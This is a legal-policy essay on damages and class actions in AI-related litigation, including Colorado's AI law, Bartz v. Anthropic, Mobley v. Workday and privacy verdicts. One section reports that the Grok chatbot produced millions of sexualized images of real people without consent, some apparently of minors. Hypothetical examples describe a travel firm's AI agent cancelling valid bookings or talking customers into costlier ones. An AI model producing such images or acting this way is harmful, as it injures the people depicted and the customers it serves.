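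Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement starts on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* makes a violation a deceptive trade practice, so the penalty comes from the state's general consumer law. That penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The consumer law counts each consumer or transaction separately. An employer that used a screening tool to reject 10,000 applicants and sent none of them the required explanation could therefore owe up to $200 million.

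In practice the employer may owe nothing. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the employer gets a notice and 60 days to cure it before any lawsuit. A company that expects a warning without a penalty has little reason to check its software beforehand. The attorney general may skip the warning if a company violated the law knowingly or "repeatedly", but the act doesn't specify whether a company has done so repeatedly when one faulty program omits 10,000 explanations. If it has, the attorney general could skip the warning for almost any software fault. The legislators more likely meant companies that offend again after a first case, and they should have written that into the act.

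### Whether private claimants should collect fixed sums

Three of the four laws in the table leave enforcement to the state. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute in 2025, Goldberg and Hansen argue that all AI regulation should do the same. They would let private people sue only under existing law, and only for harm they have actually suffered. Both authors work at the defence firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

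Goldberg and Hansen's main evidence comes from two older laws. The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text, and claimants filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The number of cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. They also cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, in which the average payout in biometric class actions was $506 for plaintiffs and $11.5 million for lawyers.

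That last comparison is between one person's payment and the fee lawyers earn for representing thousands. If $11.5 million is the fee for one case, a class of about 23,000 people receiving $506 each would get as much in total as its lawyers. $506 is not obviously too little for a worker who lost no money.

Goldberg and Hansen make a stronger argument when they say that companies settle weak claims because they can't risk losing. Suppose 2 million customers bring the same claim against a travel company that could pay any award and has only a 5% chance of losing. At $1,000 per customer, the company would pay up to $100 million to settle, which is more than the $60 million the customers say they lost. At $60 per customer, it would pay up to $6 million. The amount per customer causes most of this problem, and a legislature can reduce it without abolishing private suits.

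Existing law is also little help to someone who has lost $30. Goldberg and Hansen themselves write that states first allowed private suits under consumer law to encourage people to pursue small but real losses. Suits over trivial faults followed in California, including one against Subway over "foot-long" sandwiches that were half an inch short. In 2004, voters responded by keeping private suits but requiring claimants under the state's consumer law to show both an injury and a loss of money or property. SB 243 borrows the injury requirement, which answers much of the complaint about suits without victims.

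Public enforcement also has limits. Goldberg and Hansen report that 75% of the companies that received cure notices under California's privacy law came into compliance, and a regulator's warning may well be the quickest way to stop a continuing fault. But fixing a fault doesn't repay customers who have already lost their bookings. Regulators also need staff, and for the first year of its new AI law, Colorado gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. A company that knows this will not think it very likely that it will be caught.

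### Grok's sexualized images

The argument against high fixed sums is strongest when each loss is small. It is much weaker in the litigation over Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that time, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualized, which scales up to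 3,002,712 across the whole set. It also found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

With a sample this large, chance would move the 3 million figure by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so it is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" affects the total more than chance does. The group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) explain in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, so the total includes pictures that people requested of themselves. Conger and colleagues' own, more cautious estimate for The New York Times was at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal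 attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. All three suggest well over a million images, though none measures how many legal wrongs were committed.

In January 2026, a woman sued xAI after Grok turned a clothed photograph of her into a bikini picture. She filed a class action on behalf of everyone Grok had sexualized without consent. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) lists defective design and negligence among her claims. In March, three plaintiffs from Tennessee sued over sexual images made from photographs of them as minors. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, say that the man who made the images used an app that relied on xAI's technology, and that the class consists of thousands of minors. By July, the suit had five plaintiffs and a second defendant, the image-model developer Stability AI, which says it has robust safeguards. CyberScoop's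 *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes* reports that Musk said in January he knew of no naked underage images generated by Grok. The litigation is still at an early stage. In late September, a federal judge refused to pause a class action by women against xAI or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

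The Tennessee plaintiffs want at least $150,000 for each violation, Quartz reports. Their claims include one under Masha's Law, a federal statute for people who were sexually exploited as minors. If each of the estimated 23,338 images of children were one violation, the total would be at least $3.5 billion.

That figure is only an illustration. The estimate covers images that Grok posted on X over 11 days, while the first plaintiffs' images came from a separate app. Some of the 23,338 images may show adults who look young, or no real person, and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Many of the children will never learn that the images exist. The plaintiffs must also prove that the company, and not only its users, broke the law. Masha's Law gives a victim either actual damages or $150,000 and sets no amount per image, so a court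 may well count children instead of images. If the images showed 5,000 children, the total would be $750 million.

One plaintiff's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her at about age 11, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). At $150,000 each, she would be owed about $1.05 billion. Further images add to the harm, especially if he traded them, but 7,000 images don't cause 7,000 times the harm of one.

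But $150,000 is not excessive for each child. Lieff Cabraser describes one plaintiff with recurring nightmares and another who cannot sleep without medical help. For the rest of their lives, all three original plaintiffs will receive a notice whenever their images turn up in a criminal case. A jury could reasonably value that harm at $150,000 or more, even before adding anything for the chance that a violator escapes liability. A total in the billions could therefore be an accurate measure of the harm here, although it would result from bad arithmetic in the booking example.

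The risk that high sums will discourage useful activity also matters less here, because no amount of child sexual abuse material is worth preserving. Vanessa Baehr-Jones, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told NPR that the aim was to ensure that allowing sexually explicit AI content "does not make any business sense". Very high sums could still lead developers to block harmless edits, such as changing the colour of a swimsuit, but that loss is small compared with the benefit of protecting children.

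The same $150,000 would be harder to defend for each of the 3 million images, which range from abuse of children to jokes that users made about themselves. The total would be $450 billion. Minnesota has nevertheless, since August 1, 2026, exposed companies to fines of $500,000 per violation if their apps or websites let users make sexualized images of people without consent, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). A better statute on such images would set separate amounts for children and adults, count each person once, and let anyone who has suffered more prove the actual loss.

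## Joining the claims: class actions, collective suits and mass arbitration

In the booking example, the right sum per customer is $60 if one lawsuit covers everyone, but $30,000 if only one customer in a thousand sues and wins. Which happens depends on procedural rules and often on a contract that the customers accepted without reading.

### How an American court certifies a class

The result of a class action binds the whole group, including people who took no part in it, so a federal judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The group must be too large for its members to join the suit one by one, and they must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs, who bring the suit, must have claims typical of the rest, and they and their lawyers must be fit to represent everyone else. A class that wants money usually must also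 show that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is better than the other ways of resolving the dispute.

Predominance is often the hardest test. A question is common if it has the same answer for every class member, such as whether the travel firm's agent had a fault that made it cancel valid bookings. Whether a particular customer lost a booking is an individual question, but the firm's logs can be checked in seconds. If one customer missed a wedding and another rebooked in five minutes, a judge could still decide liability for the whole class and set each customer's damages later.

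Once a judge has certified a class that seeks money, its members receive notice and can opt out. Those who opt out can sue alone, and those who do nothing stay in. This default matters when losses are small, because most people do nothing. If customers had to opt in and 1% did, the firm would owe 20,000 × $60 = $1.2 million, and skipping the $5 million fix would still be cheaper. The European Union's 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved consumer bodies sue for groups of consumers, but each member state chooses between opting in and opting out. Germany makes consumers register, while the Netherlands generally includes its own residents unless they leave, so the same fault could cost the firm far more per customer in the Netherlands than in Germany.

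### One model, many outputs

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions separately, so no single explanation covered why all the women had lost out. Claims become more alike when one AI model replaces many decision-makers. If one program had ranked every Wal-Mart employee, experts could have tested it for bias once, and the result would have applied to everyone it ranked. Tenants have made this kind of argument against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords who once set them separately. The defendants reply that the software only recommends rents and that each landlord decides. Any firm that has a person approve a model's suggestions can make the same argument, even if that person approves every one.

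AI can also make claims less alike. Unlike a web page, which shows every visitor the same text, a chatbot words its answers differently for each user, and may answer the same question in two ways because developers build in some randomness. Suppose the travel firm's agent, instead of cancelling bookings, had talked customers into more expensive ones. If each claim depended on what the agent told the customer and whether the customer believed it, a court might have to read 2 million conversations. Human salespeople vary their pitches too, though, and variation blocks a class action only if it affects the legal claim.

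One way legislators can influence whether claims can be joined is to attach liability to how the model is made. If the law requires a firm to test an agent before release, a firm that skips the test has breached the same duty to every customer. In copyright, for example, a developer's records can show which books it copied into its library, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is too close to a particular novel means comparing the two texts, and perhaps asking what the user typed.

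The other option is to relax the proof of causation. Massachusetts forbids employers from making job applicants take a lie detector test. In *Baker v. CVS*, an applicant argued that an AI-scored video interview was such a test. On that theory, everyone who took the interview has a claim, whether or not CVS hired them. The Illinois law on fingerprints works similarly. Such rules compensate people who may have lost nothing, so the amount per person needs to be modest.

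Some harms can be proved only for a group. Suppose the travel firm's agent also decides whether to grant $10 goodwill refunds, and a fault makes it refuse 1.2 million requests where a sound agent would have refused 1 million. A sound agent's answers would also vary from run to run, so nobody can tell which 200,000 refusals the fault caused. Each refused customer can show only a one-in-six chance of having lost money to the fault. Civil courts normally require more than one in two, so a claim brought alone would fail, even though the firm has kept $2 million it should have paid out.

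In 1984 the law professor David Rosenberg proposed an answer to this problem for people exposed to toxic substances. Courts would make the defendant pay for all the harm it caused and divide the money in proportion to the chance that it had harmed each person. Here every refused customer would get $1.67. That deters the firm correctly but compensates people badly, since a million of them lost nothing and the rest recover a sixth of their loss. Courts have been reluctant to adopt the idea without legislation. The Supreme Court allowed workers to rely on a statistical sample in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), but only because each of them could have used it in a separate lawsuit. That decision doesn't help refused customers, because one who sued alone would lose if the only evidence was a one-in-six chance of having been harmed.

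Claims to a share of profits can run into a related problem. Removing any one obscure novel from a language model's training data would leave the model working equally well, so no single novelist can show that the developer profited from their book, even though the model might be too poor to sell if all the obscure novels were removed. American law generally treats a class as a collection of individual claims, so if each novelist's claim is worth nothing, the class recovers nothing. A legislature that wanted the novelists to recover would probably have to create a claim that belonged to the group.

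### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claims. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from September 2020 and whom its software did not recommend. That July, she extended it to applicants assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired.

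Unlike a class action, a collective action under federal age discrimination law includes only people who opt in. Its first stage also requires less proof, and the company can later ask the judge to break up the group. Lin's ruling decided who should hear about the case and left open whether the software discriminates.

Workday argued that employers use its tools differently, which is the *Wal-Mart* argument with thousands of companies in place of thousands of managers. Lin thought the central question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages older applicants, was common to all of them. Workday also objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. She answered that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from being told about the case.

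Mobley's case is a good test of developer liability, because suing one developer is far easier than suing every employer that used its product. But applicants rarely know what software rejected them, so the requirement to opt in is a serious obstacle. If Mobley wins, the court will also have to work out who would otherwise have got a job and at what salary, and those answers can differ for each applicant even if the same model screened them all.

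### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The largest copyright class settlement in history came from a lawsuit against an AI company, although no AI system did the copying. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used file-sharing software and direct downloads to obtain more than 7 million copies of books from three pirate libraries: Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued in August 2024.

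American copyright law permits some copying without consent as "fair use". In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this covered training Claude on the writers' books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought (*Order on Fair Use*, 2025). It did not cover building a permanent library from pirated copies. The writers did not allege that Claude had ever given users copies of their work.

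Anthropic then opposed a class, arguing that nobody could work out which books it had downloaded or who owned them. Alsup's reply, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), relied heavily on material that Anthropic held. Along with the LibGen and PiLiMi files, the company had downloaded catalogues that gave each book's title, author and ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. The LibGen catalogue also listed a code computed from each file, which can be used to check whether a file is the one the catalogue describes. Anthropic's expert pointed to user-reported errors, but these came to about one for every 400 books. Alsup certified a class for these two libraries in July 2025.

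The judge refused to certify a class for Books3, where some file names were as uninformative as "math", and another for the scanned books, having already found most of that copying lawful. Awkwardly, the Books3 refusal makes companies with poor records harder to sue. A legislature could remove that advantage by requiring firms to keep logs and letting courts presume against firms whose logs are missing.

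Copyright law awards statutory damages per work, however many copies were made, so the owner of *The Good Nurse*, one of the plaintiffs' books, could recover only once for Anthropic's five copies. The class also included only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered the copyright in time, which American law requires for statutory damages. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of copies.

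| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100 | Settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic asked a federal appeals court to review the certification before the list existed. The company was estimating damages from 5 million works, which would come to $3.75 billion even at $750 each. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reports that it told the court the class put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle whatever the merits. Two weeks later it asked for a pause before the December trial, arguing that notices to as many as 7 million people would damage its reputation, according to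 Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025). IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025) reports that by August 26 the two sides had signed a binding outline of a settlement, and Anthropic asked the appeals court to put its requests on hold.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest and to destroy the pirated files. In return, the copyright owners gave up claims over past copying of the listed works, but kept any claims over Claude's outputs or over conduct from August 25, 2025 onwards. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The class lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. She awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8%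 of the fund, which was still 3.75 times the value of their hours.

Owners claimed 449,731 works, or 93% of the list, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026). In consumer class actions, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the median claim rate among people notified was 9%. Most authors will fill in a form for $3,000, but many travellers won't for $60, so the travel firm should have to credit its customers' accounts directly. The first payment to the book owners is about $2,204 per work. Once Anthropic pays the last $450 million, due by September 2027, the total should be a little over $3,100 per work even after fees, because those who claimed share the money for works that nobody claimed.

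No class member appealed Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in time. Two groups of law firms appealed, but they dispute only the attorney fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). Some authors who opted out are suing separately and have agreed with Anthropic to mediate by June 14, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

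Alsup had predicted that authors and publishers would seldom disagree over who owned what. Critics thought this optimistic, and Authors Alliance complained in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) that the certification glossed over how hard it is to identify a book's owners. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments would be made by November 15, 2026, but only for works whose claimants agreed on the split. For the other works, the administrator extended the time for submitting evidence from 30 days to 60. In October, an authors' group told the court that the process was confusing and favoured publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). These disputes delay compensation without reducing what Anthropic pays.

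### What the settlement deterred

The settlement came too late to affect how Anthropic acquired the books in question or the next ones, so any deterrent effect is on later decisions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Anthropic finished the downloads in 2022. In February 2024, six months before the lawsuit, it hired a former Google executive to find books by other means, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed copies.

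For piracy, that effect should be strong. If each work's owner lost one $15 sale, the harm was about $7 million, and $1.5 billion would be the right total only if a company that did this had roughly a one-in-200 chance of having to pay. Compared with a licence fee, however, $3,100 per work is unremarkable. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence to train an AI model. But Alsup held that training on a lawfully bought book needs no licence, so in his view the fee is for permission that the authors had no right to sell.

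The price also doesn't depend on what Claude does. Anthropic would have owed the same whether Claude had ten users or a hundred million. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys and scans one second-hand copy of every book owes the authors nothing, even though its model competes with their writing just as much. The settlement therefore does little to deter the competition that worries some writers.

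A developer also can't be certain that piracy will cost it anything. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge of the same court treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of training that was fair use. It predicts that some companies will buy licences they don't strictly need, just to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

### Arbitration clauses and mass arbitration

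The class in *Bartz* existed because Anthropic copied its members' work, not because they had agreed to any terms. The travel firm's customers accepted its terms when they booked, and those terms may require them to bring disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against customers who complained of a $30.22 charge, even though California's courts considered it unfair. In 2018 it enforced such clauses against workers too. With a clause like this, the travel firm can expect to pay almost nothing, because few people are likely to pursue any of the 2 million separate $30 claims.

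Claimants' lawyers responded by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. Companies had often promised to pay most of the arbitration fees, partly so that courts would accept the clauses as fair. When 6,250 couriers filed claims against the delivery company DoorDash in 2019, its share of the fees was $1,900 per claim, or nearly $12 million before any hearing. DoorDash refused to pay. In 2020, Judge Alsup, who later certified the class in *Bartz*, ordered it to arbitrate with about 5,000 of the couriers and noted the irony that the company now preferred a class settlement. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after about 75,000 users of its Echo speakers filed claims, many over voice recordings.

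If 20,000 of the travel firm's customers filed for arbitration at $1,900 each, the firm would face $38 million in fees over losses of $600,000, more than enough to make the $5 million fix worthwhile. But the fees are the same whether or not the claims are valid, so a firm whose agent had worked perfectly might also pay millions to settle. Arbitration bodies set the fees to cover their own costs, so the fees would provide the right deterrent only by coincidence.

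Since January 2024, the American Arbitration Association has charged companies a flat $8,125 to start a mass arbitration, with fees for each claim due only later. Companies have rewritten their arbitration clauses so that a few test cases go first while the rest wait, although in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024) a federal appeals court refused to enforce one set of such rules. Some companies don't pay the fees. Samsung declined to pay them for tens of thousands of claims under the Illinois biometric privacy law, and in 2024 the Seventh Circuit held that the trial judge could not force it to pay.

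A state legislature can do little about this, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws against such clauses. Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 2022 for sexual harassment and assault. A state that sues in its own name is not bound by the customers' agreement.

### Whether certification forces defendants to settle

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, made the best-known arguments for and against class actions. In 1995, he ruled that people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products could not sue as a class. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 individual trials, but a single class trial could have cost them $25 billion, and he thought they would settle to avoid that risk. In 2004, he allowed 17 million borrowers to sue as a class. He reasoned that the realistic alternative was no lawsuits, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues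 for $30".

The two decisions are consistent. People with HIV had losses large enough to sue over individually, so separate trials could show whether their claims were weak. Nobody brings a separate suit over $30, so separate trials can't test those claims.

Joining claims doesn't by itself raise what a defendant should expect to pay. At $60 per customer and a 5% chance of losing, the travel firm would expect to pay $6 million in one class trial or in 2 million separate ones. But a single trial carries a 5% chance of owing $120 million at once, and managers may settle for more than $6 million to avoid that risk, especially if losing would cost them the company. The pressure to settle becomes severe mainly when statutory damages are far above the customers' actual losses.

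*Bartz* supports part of the objection. Alsup had ruled against the pirated library before he certified the class, so the claim was not weak. The amount is not clearly inflated either. $1.5 billion was a reasonable price if Anthropic thought it had an even chance of losing in the end and expected a jury to award about $6,200 per work, near the bottom of the ordinary range. The class was also under pressure to settle, since Martínez-Olguín noted that a verdict of many billions might exceed constitutional limits.

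But with possible damages ranging from $362 million to $72 billion, continuing to litigate was very dangerous. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and Wolters Kluwer describes the case as "bet-the-company" litigation. Anthropic had a serious legal argument, as *Kadrey* shows, but gave up the chance to have an appeals court consider it by settling. If damages in class cases had been capped at $5,000 per work, the worst outcome would have been $2.4 billion, and the company might have risked an appeal.

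Without a class, most authors' small claims would vanish, but the big publishers' claims would not. A search of the settlement's list of works for "Wiley" returns about 20,000 works, according to Wolters Kluwer. At $3,000 each, those would be worth $60 million, enough to justify suing alone. An author with one book would have had to risk a costly federal lawsuit for an award that might be $750. Any owner could have left the class and sought up to $150,000 per work, but owners validly opted out on time for only 1,802 works, fewer than 1 in 250. That is partly because the settlement was a decent offer, but the low number also suggests that few authors would have sued by themselves.

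## Cutting down damages owed to private claimants

Most class actions settle, so American judges seldom have to decide whether a company must pay a fixed sum multiplied by millions. When a case reaches a verdict, some statutes let the judge choose the amount, as the Seventh Circuit says the Illinois biometric law does. If the statute sets a minimum, a judge can go below it only by finding that the total violates the Constitution. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution's Due Process Clauses, which restrict how governments may take property, as a ban on grossly excessive awards.

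### The test from 1919

The test for whether statutory damages are too high comes from *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). A railway in Arkansas had overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each. State law gave an overcharged passenger between $50 and $300, and each sister won $75, about 114 times her loss. The Supreme Court upheld the awards, holding that a statutory award is unlawful only if it is so severe as to be "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The Court said the legislature could base the sum on the public wrong instead of the passenger's loss, and noted that a railway had "numberless opportunities" to overcharge.

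That reasoning makes economic sense. If one overcharged passenger in 114 sued and won, $75 would be exactly the right price.

Much tighter limits apply to punitive damages, which a jury adds to a victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and that more than four times might be close to the limit. Judges also weigh how blameworthy the conduct was and what civil penalties the law sets for similar wrongs.

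The tests differ partly because a statute gives fair warning. A company can read it and calculate its potential liability beforehand, whereas a jury sets punitive damages after the event. But the two tests allow very different amounts. The travel firm's $6 billion in statutory damages is 100 times the harm, a lower multiple than the one the Court approved in *Williams*. Under the *State Farm* ratio, punitive damages would rarely exceed nine times the harm, or $540 million, on top of $60 million in compensation.

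The comparison with *Williams* is misleading, however, because the sisters sued only for themselves, whereas a class action covers everyone affected.

### *Wakefield v. ViSalus*

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 entitles people to at least $500 for each automated or prerecorded call they did not consent to. The best-known dispute over total damages under the Act involved recorded messages, not AI. But in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, confirmed that the Act covers AI-generated voices, so a firm whose AI agent phones people without their consent could owe the same minimum damages per call.

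ViSalus sold weight-loss products through a network of its own customers and wanted lapsed members back. According to *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc* (Tallman, 2022), ViSalus had a system by 2015 that could make tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield received five recorded messages that April, two years after she left the network. In 2019 an Oregon jury found that ViSalus had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls. At $500 per call, the company owed $925,220,000.

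ViSalus's violation was partly technical. Members had given the company their phone numbers, but its forms lacked a written disclosure that FCC rules had required since 2013. Two months after the verdict, the FCC excused ViSalus from that requirement for nearly all the period in question. The waiver came too late to help, because ViSalus had already told the trial court it would not argue that the class had consented.

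The trial judge refused to reduce the award. Congress had set damages at $500 per violation, and the judge thought that due process did not require a court to consider the total. In October 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. Tallman, writing for a unanimous panel, held that a total can be unlawful even though each $500 is lawful, because the test in *Williams* is whether an award is proportionate to the offence, and that test does not depend on taking violations one at a time. He also drew on *Parker v. Time Warner* (2003), decided by the Second Circuit in New York. Fixed damages and class actions both exist partly to encourage people to sue over small losses, and when a lawsuit combines them, the total can far exceed what either was meant to achieve.

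The Ninth Circuit declined to apply the *State Farm* ratios to statutory damages. It told the trial judge to consider seven factors: the award to each person, the total, the nature and persistence of the violations, the company's culpability, awards in similar cases, whether the violations were substantive or technical, and the circumstances of the case. The factors came from lawsuits by farmworkers, where judges were choosing a sum within a range set by Congress. The factors are unweighted, and the last one could cover anything. Tallman stressed that a total would fail the test "only very rarely" if the amount per violation was lawful, but did not say whether this total failed.

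The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, and in February 2024 the trial court avoided deciding whether the $925 million award was unconstitutionally large. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, explains that the court ordered class members to file claims first. The court thought that if 15% or fewer did so, the amount claimed would probably raise no constitutional problem, and it might return some or all of the rest to ViSalus. It did not explain why 15% of the award, or $139 million, would be acceptable. The most prominent American case on excessive statutory totals therefore gave judges a list of factors but no example of how to use them to set an amount.

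Not every federal appeals court accepts the Ninth Circuit's starting point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022), some have suggested that a total is lawful whenever the amount per violation is lawful. The Supreme Court has never said how *Williams* applies to a total for many violations.

### How far judges have cut

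The Eighth Circuit had already approved a reduction in *Golan v. FreeEats* (2019). A marketing company had made about 3.2 million recorded calls in a week to promote a film, and damages at $500 per call came to $1.6 billion. The trial judge cut them to $10 per call, or $32 million. The Eighth Circuit agreed that $1.6 billion was far out of proportion. The company had plausibly believed the calls were legal, and only about 7% of the people who answered stayed on the line long enough to hear about the film. Those are good reasons to reduce the damages, but they don't explain why the right amount was $10 per call rather than $2 or $50.

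*Montera v. Premier Nutrition* concerned Joint Juice, a drink that its maker had deceptively marketed in New York. The jury found actual losses of $1.49 million. New York law allowed $550 per sale, and the buyers asked for that amount, or $91 million in total. The trial judge relied on *State Farm* and awarded $50 per sale, or $8.3 million. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit set that award aside because the judge should have used the *Wakefield* factors. As Inside Class Actions points out, the judge could still award $8.3 million after applying those factors.

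The table applies the same proportional cuts to the travel firm, for which the right total is $120 million. One column starts from $1,000 per cancellation and the other from $1,000 per customer.

| Share of the full total that remains | Travel firm, from $6 billion | Travel firm, from $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in *Golan* | $120 million | $40 million |
| 9%, as the trial judge decided in *Montera* | $545 million | $182 million |
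| 15%, as the trial court suggested in *Wakefield* | $900 million | $300 million |

The *Golan* cut happens to give exactly the right total when applied to $6 billion, but it gives only $40 million when applied to $2 billion, which is less than the customers lost. Two of the other results would bankrupt a firm with $500 million in assets.

### *Frasco v. Flo Health*

A much larger award may soon test *Wakefield*. Flo, a period-tracking app, contained Meta software that developers use to measure how people use their apps. The software isn't AI, but it ran the same way for every user. New users had to complete a survey, whose questions included whether they wanted to get pregnant and when their last period had started. The software sent information from the survey to Meta, although Flo had promised to keep it confidential.

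On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken a 1960s California eavesdropping law, which sets damages of $5,000 per violation. The users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). That request avoids a dispute over whether each answer to the Flo app's survey was a separate violation. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reports that one of the lawyers told the judge some 1.6 million people might be able to claim. Damages would then come to $8 billion, or $40 billion if each of the survey's five questions counted as a violation.

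In September 2025, Donato refused to break up the class, overturn the verdict or order a new trial (Northern District of California, *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions*, 2025). At a hearing later that month he favoured the users' plan for calculating and distributing damages but did not rule on it, and he had not set the damages by August 2026. Dinzeo and Swift (2026), in *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*, still described the award as potential. Meta has said that it will appeal, and *Wakefield* binds Donato's court.

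Several of the *Wakefield* factors favour the users more than they favoured the plaintiffs in the ViSalus case. The collection lasted more than two years, the information was intimate, and the jury had to find that Meta acted intentionally. When Donato certified the class, he also cited evidence that Meta and Google had tried to keep collecting the information after Flo wanted to remove their software. But $8 billion would be one of the largest awards in any privacy case, and the users did not have to prove that anyone had lost money.

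Google faced the same California claim and settled before the trial. It is paying $48 million, Flo $8 million and the analytics company Flurry $3.5 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*. In October 2026 Donato said he would approve these deals, Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports. The nationwide class has about 13 million members, so the $59.5 million would come to less than $5 each if everyone claimed. Meta could owe $5,000 to each Californian among them for much the same conduct. Google may have had a stronger defence, but a thousandfold difference also suggests the parties had little idea what a court would order.

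### Whether judges should cut at all

The main objection to these reductions is that the legislature has already set the amount of damages. Congress capped class action damages in its debt collection law at $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. It put no such limit in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, and it added none when it toughened the Act in 2019. In an earlier case about credit card receipts, the Ninth Circuit itself held that "enormous" potential liability was not a reason to block a class action, since Congress could have limited that liability and had not.

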